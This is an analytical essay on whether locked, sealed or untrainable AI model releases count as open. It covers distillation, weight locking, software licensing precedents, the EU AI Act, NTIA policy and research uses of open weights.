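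*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports training a student model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using only text answers from a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The training used four teacher answers per problem and a checklist of 4 to 12 items for grading the student's own attempts. The student gained 21 to 41 points on four of the seven scores and less than 2 on the other three. An earlier technique called GAD trains a second network to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student for fooling it. GAD gained only 2 to 7 points on the same four scores.

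The gains also depend on the student's size. *BRIDGE* (2025) notes that a student with a billion weights or fewer normally needs the teacher's answers for nearly the whole dataset, and looks for ways to use far fewer because every call to a hosted teacher costs money. Someone who has downloaded a sealed model can generate answers on their own hardware for the price of electricity, unless the sealed program meters them. Distilling a sealed download may therefore be easier than distilling a hosted model, whose owner can charge for answers and close suspicious accounts.

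The sealed program can still alter the text it outputs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* describes watermarks that let the owner recognise a student model trained on the text, and small changes that make the answers less useful for training. These defences are at an early stage, and most tests of them assume a mild attack in which the adversary asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

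Distillation copies only what appears in the teacher's answers. If the teacher refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the student would have to learn that from another source. But the student is an ordinary model with readable weights, so its owner can train it further on any other data. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which improves the technique, warns that students can also pick up undesirable behaviour from the teacher and that better distillation makes capabilities easier to copy.

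### Using an unchanged model as an agent

Some users can get more from a model without training it, most simply by adding worked examples to the prompt. In the tests on OPT-66B, this gave 89.3 percent accuracy on film reviews and 81.3 on reading comprehension, against 92.0 and 84.0 after training with MeZO. On yes/no questions, though, adding examples lowered accuracy from 66.8 to 62.8 percent, while MeZO raised it to 73.8.

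A user can also get more right answers by running the model several times on the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.2 and a program can recognise a right answer, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. When no program can check the answers, the user can choose the most common one. Hayes and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, Qwen2.5 models without reinforcement learning solved more school mathematics problems than versions trained with it.

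A programmer makes a model act in steps by running it in a loop. For example, to find the cheapest supplier of a spare part, a program gives the model the task and a list of permitted commands, such as searching the web or opening a page. The model outputs one command. The program carries it out, adds the result to the input and runs the model again, until the model outputs a supplier's name instead of a command. Each round uses ordinary forward passes on a longer input.

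Errors add up in such a loop. If each of 20 steps has a 0.95 probability of success, the whole task succeeds 36 percent of the time. If the program can detect a failed step and allow a second, independent attempt, the probability for each step rises to 0.9975 and the task succeeds 95 percent of the time. But real failures are often hard to detect, and they are often not independent, since a model that misunderstands the task once will probably do so again. A loop can't correct such a weakness the way training can, because it only draws on abilities the model already has.

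Such loops work even with sealed weights, but a developer who controls the inference program could limit input length or the number of answers per hour. Such a limit would make long tasks harder to automate, but it would also affect someone who only wants to summarise long documents.

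## Whether a model that cannot be trained counts as open

Users can do a lot with a model they can only run, but "open" usually means they can do more than that. Programmers faced a similar question decades ago, because software can be released as a compiled program that people can run or as source code that they can also change.

### Source code and compiled code

Someone who has a compiled program without its source code can use it, but changing it is slow and difficult. The *GNU General Public License v3* (GPL), one of the most widely used free software licences, therefore defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and object code as every other form. Anyone who distributes a compiled GPL program must also offer its source code.

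This definition depends on what people prefer to edit, so it doesn't matter how hard the compiled form is to reverse. Even if a decompiler could turn a program back into readable code in ten minutes, the compiled file would still be object code, because the program's author would never choose to edit it. By this standard, a low locking factor doesn't make a release open. Yang and colleagues recovered the weights behind TaylorMLP in minutes, but the file people download is still not the one its developer would edit.

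Locked and sealed releases have precedents in software. The Open Source Definition, the standard test for software licences, rules out deliberately obfuscated source code, and SpecDef does something similar to weights. TiVo published the source code of the GPL software in its video recorders, but the recorders would not run modified versions. In response, version 3 of the GPL, published in 2007, required makers of consumer devices to supply whatever owners need to install their changes. A sealed model works like the recorder, because the key server rejects any program that the developer hasn't approved.

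### The source code of a model

People disagree about which part of a model corresponds to source code. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that it is the training data, because the data is how the model gets programmed. If he is right, weights published without their training data are object code, whatever their precision.

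The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, makes the opposing argument in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It points out that programmers can reliably rebuild a program from its source code, while even a model's creators find its training hard to repeat. It adds that practitioners don't necessarily use the training data to change a finished model.

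The Open Source Initiative's own community disagreed on this. In *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, a participant reported a poll in which 13 of 15 people chose data and two chose weights. A poll of 15 people in the middle of a dispute is weak evidence of what practitioners in general think. Another participant compared publishing only the weights to giving someone a compiled program under a generous licence.

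Both sides are probably right about different kinds of change. A developer starts from the weights to teach a model a new language or stop it refusing harmless requests. But Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it, so a developer who wants a model without dangerous biological knowledge may do better to filter the data and train again.

When a developer has two versions of the same weights, the source code is the version it would use to fine-tune the model. For a ternary model, that is the master weights file, which Microsoft labels as the one for training. The developer of a DLR-Lock model would fine-tune the original and lock the result again, and with Private Mask Pre-Training it would fine-tune using the mask. In these cases, a public release without the developer's version is object code.

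A four-bit file is harder to classify. If OpenAI kept higher-precision master weights for gpt-oss, it would probably use those, not the published file, for further training. If it deleted them, the published file is the best version that exists and therefore counts as the source code, despite its low precision.

### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which carries the GPL's idea over to models. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must have access to the preferred form for modifying it. This form has three parts:

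- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system
- the complete code for training and running the system
- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings

The definition has no rule on file formats or the number of bits per weight. But its examples of parameters include checkpoints from key stages of training and the optimizer's final state. Running a model doesn't require the optimizer's state, so the drafters evidently had more in mind than a file that runs. Master weights would fit this list better than the optimizer's state does, since every further training step starts from them.

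The list is just illustrative, however, and in an article on open weights the Open Source Initiative describes intermediate checkpoints as only nice to have. The Initiative says the whole requirement exists so that everyone has the same rights and ability as the original developers to develop the system further. Locks conflict more clearly with this reason than with the list, because a private mask gives its owner an ability that nobody else has.

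The form of the weights rarely decides whether a model meets the definition, because most open-weight models fail it for other reasons. Volunteers who tested the definition found that five models or model families passed, among them EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts or had unsuitable licence terms. gpt-oss would fail at any precision, since OpenAI published neither its training data nor its training code. The volunteers' results are not certifications, because the Initiative doesn't review individual models.

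The Initiative considers open weights a halfway step that lets people fine-tune, adapt and deploy a model but not understand how it was made. A locked model offers less, because the lock obstructs fine-tuning.

### The European exemption

In the European Union the question has legal consequences. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider is exempt from these duties if it licenses people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

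The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends to follow them in enforcement.

The only official text that comes close to addressing format is European Commission (2025), which asks providers to publish the required information in a format, and with enough clarity, that people can access, use, modify and distribute the model. Since the weights are among the items that must be public, the natural reading is that they too must come in a modifiable format, though a provider could argue that the sentence covers only the accompanying information. The text does not address numerical precision or the cost of modification.

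The Commission also defines modification as anyone's right to alter the model freely, without payment or other restrictions. This is a licence condition, so it concerns legal permission. A lawyers' summary on LexBlog describes it as an unrestricted right to adapt or fine-tune. A provider could grant this right in full and still publish a file that makes fine-tuning six times as expensive. Only the sentence on format would count against such a release, and it sets no threshold.

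The Commission allows licences to restrict particular uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and use objective criteria. DLR-Lock hinders all training, so a provider would find it difficult to defend the lock as a proportionate safety measure.

The guidelines are stricter about payment. A provider loses the exemption if users must pay for a service to make the model work, as they would with a sealed model and a paid key server. Selling the secret mask to commercial users while giving it to researchers for free would resemble the dual licensing that the Commission also rules out. A provider with a free key server could still lose the exemption if the server collected personal data, because the Commission treats required data as payment unless the provider uses it only to keep the model secure.

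A provider whose model doesn't qualify as open may still publish it, but must prepare the required documentation. According to the guidelines, from 2 August 2026 the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### Widely available weights

American officials approached openness as a question of risk. The NTIA (National Telecommunications and Information Administration), which advises the US president on telecommunications, studied powerful models with widely available weights because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required it to. It names three consequences of publishing weights:

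- People can customise the model beyond what its developer intended.
- The developer can't see or control how people use it and can't withdraw it.
- People can run it on their own computers without sharing their data with the developer.

The NTIA's report includes fine-tuning, merging models and quantization in its account of customisation. It therefore covers precision only as something users change after release, and doesn't discuss developers who publish only rounded weights. The report also excludes models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which leaves out most of the models on which researchers have tried locks.

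President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The concept therefore no longer has its legal setting, but it is still useful for describing what changes when weights become public.

A provider benefits under the EU's AI Act from showing that people can modify its model, but in a US risk assessment like the NTIA's it benefits from showing that they can't. A developer with a locked model might be tempted to make both arguments, but a lock strong enough to reduce the risk substantially would also undermine its claim to the AI Act's exemption.

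### The tests applied to each form

The table applies the three tests to the releases in the earlier sections. It assumes that each release has a licence as permissive as Apache 2.0 and, for the Open Source AI Definition, that the developer also publishes its training code and data information. The verdicts are interpretations, because neither the Initiative nor any authority appears to have ruled on such a case.

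| Release | Run | Inspect | Modify | Share | Open Source AI Definition | EU exemption | NTIA concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible | Likely | Fits |
| Ternary files without master weights | Yes | Yes | Mainly with adapters | Yes | Doubtful | Likely | Fits |
| Locked weights | Yes, sometimes slowly | Partly | At extra cost | Yes | Fails | Doubtful | Mostly fits |
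| Compiled files | On one type of hardware | Hardly | After decompiling | Yes | Fails | Unlikely | Partly fits |
| Sealed weights | While the developer allows it | No | Only as the developer allows | Only in encrypted form | Fails | Fails | Doesn't fit |

Ternary files without master weights fit the Open Source AI Definition less well than low-precision files do, because their developer almost certainly has a version better suited to training. The two kinds of file do equally well on the other two tests, since anyone can attach an adapter to either.

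Locked weights are the hardest case for the EU exemption. Anyone can read and alter the published weights, and an expert can often remove the lock. But a provider that uses DLR-Lock has replaced the original weights of every MLP, so whether "the weights" are public depends on whether the term means the weights the published model runs on or the ones pretraining produced.

A compiled file could come closer to qualifying if its developer published a separate description of the architecture, which would also make the file much easier to decompile. Sealed weights meet none of the definitions because outsiders cannot read them. The NTIA's second consequence doesn't apply to them either, because the developer can withdraw the model, as Google does when a Gemini server loses contact for too long.

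### The case for counting locked models as open

A lock, as Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple define it, constrains only fine-tuning. Users could still run the model without permission, keep their data on their own machines and share copies, and the developer could never take the model away. The NTIA notes that hospitals and banks value local use for confidentiality. Many of them may never want to train a model.

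Size can also make training expensive. Grok-1 is too large for most people to fine-tune, but nobody says this means its weights aren't open. It would seem odd to disqualify a locked model with 0.6 billion weights because the lock makes training cost six times as much, while accepting a far larger model that costs much more to train.

Grok-1's size would also make it hard for xAI to fine-tune, whereas the developer of a locked model keeps a version that is easier to fine-tune and gives everyone else the harder one. The GPL's definition accounts for this difference, but a limit on cost would not. Software that anyone may run but only its maker can readily change is called freeware, a term that also describes a locked model fairly well.

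The argument from convenience to most users is reasonable but limited. DLR-Lock doesn't quite meet the definition, though, because locking also made the models somewhat worse and slower.

### What researchers would lose

The strongest evidence that modification matters comes from CSET, which reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models. It found 258 that needed access to the weights and sorted them by what the researchers did. The last column of the table adds what would still be possible if the weights could be read but not trained.

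| Use of the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible without training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | No |
| Examining its internals | 27% | Partly |
| Compressing it | 27% | Partly |
| Other modifications | 16% | Partly |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | No |
| Combining it with other models | 8% | Partly |
| Testing hardware | 1% | For running only |

A model that can be run but not trained can be only partly examined, because some kinds of examination need gradients. In one case that CSET describes, researchers altered images so that a model gave an output of their choice more than 80 percent of the time. Attacks like this use gradients, so a lock that hinders the backward pass, which computes them, would also hinder people looking for security flaws.

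Trainable weights have benefited researchers, who could build on an existing model instead of pretraining their own. Researchers at Ohio State University trained open models on a chemistry dataset they had built, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Others continued pretraining GPT-2 on Spanish text. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to develop prefix-tuning, an alternative to full fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. Their work has been cited more than 4,000 times.

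The 67 percent describes research that already depended on the weights, because CSET deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. It doesn't show how many people who download a model ever train it. The sample also favours frequently cited papers that name a model in their title or abstract, and nearly 90 percent of the papers had academic authors. These limits hardly affect the claim that untrainable models would obstruct research, but they matter a lot for a claim about what the general public would lose.

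Researchers could sometimes fine-tune closed models instead, through OpenAI and other providers, but CSET found only eight papers that did so, all with GPT-3 models. Of the about 200 papers on closed models that it reviewed, 137 used one, and almost all of these only prompted it.

### Definitions of an open-weight model

Most releases fail the Open Source AI Definition, so the more practical question is whether an untrainable model still counts as open-weight. Casper and colleagues write that releases that depend on hardware locking, homomorphic encryption or split inference are not open-weight in the traditional sense, because users can't independently run the full model.

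Their reason concerns running the model, so it rules out sealed weights but not a locked file that works on any computer. Özcan and colleagues are stricter, using the term only for models whose weights people can download and freely modify and fine-tune. Under this definition, a lock that worked would disqualify a model, but one that an expert could remove in an afternoon would not.

Özcan and colleagues include fine-tuning in their definition of open-weight because they care about governance, and the ability to repurpose a model makes its weights hard to govern. They doubt that licences can do much about this. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for the Chinese military anyway. That is an argument for technical measures like locks, even though a successfully locked model would no longer be open-weight under their definition. These positions are consistent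 because they propose several tiers of release and don't treat openness as a goal in itself.

### Staged access and hosted fine-tuning

A developer who isn't ready to publish weights can widen access in steps. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that can go from a few users sending requests to a hosted model, to monitored public access, and eventually to open weights. Its service, Tinker, adds hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate step. Users supply the data, choose the loss function and write the training loop, while the company keeps the weights on its servers.

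This reverses what a locked download offers.

| | Locked download | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| User's data stays on the user's machine | Yes | No |
| User can adapt the model | At extra cost | Yes, under the host's rules |
| Developer can notice misuse | No | Yes |
| Developer can withdraw access | No | Yes |
| Model stays available for repeating an experiment | Yes | Until the host retires it |

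Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, claims that such services capture most of the benefits of openness. CSET is less enthusiastic, because commercial services reveal little about how they train a model, which weakens any scientific result. However, CSET took OpenAI's service as its standard, and Tinker gives users more control. CSET mentions researchers from Virginia and Princeton who invented a simpler objective for aligning models and couldn't have tested it through a service like OpenAI's. A service that accepts custom error measures might have been enough. Users of hosted fine-tuning still can't examine the weights, which tied with compression as the second most common use in CSET's sample.

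Thinking Machines would separately let vetted researchers train the model. This is reasonable because people had to study open weights to learn how shallow models' refusals are. Thinking Machines also points to the winners of a US government contest in automated security, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Blocking training would hinder such defenders as much as attackers.

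The stages are supposed to produce evidence, and the hosts differ on how much freedom to allow while collecting it. Thinking Machines lists guardrails among the advantages of hosting. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer that uses hosted fine-tuning to rehearse an open-weight release will usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Thinking Machines also wants the stages to move fast enough to keep up with AI progress, but the NTIA cites research that puts the time needed to study the social effects of a release at weeks, months or sometimes years.

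Hardware locking could serve as another stage, but Casper and colleagues doubt it will help safety outside niche applications, because it needs specialised, secure hardware that smaller developers may not be able to afford. They put the practical limit for homomorphic encryption at models with tens of millions of weights, less than a tenth the size of the smallest model that Sakamoto and colleagues locked.

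A locked download fits poorly into such a sequence, because the developer can neither watch what people do with it nor take it back if somebody removes the lock. The developer should therefore test the model's safety as if the lock were gone. Thinking Machines took a similar approach to refusals before it published its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, tested them, and released the original models after finding that these versions added no material risk beyond existing open models.
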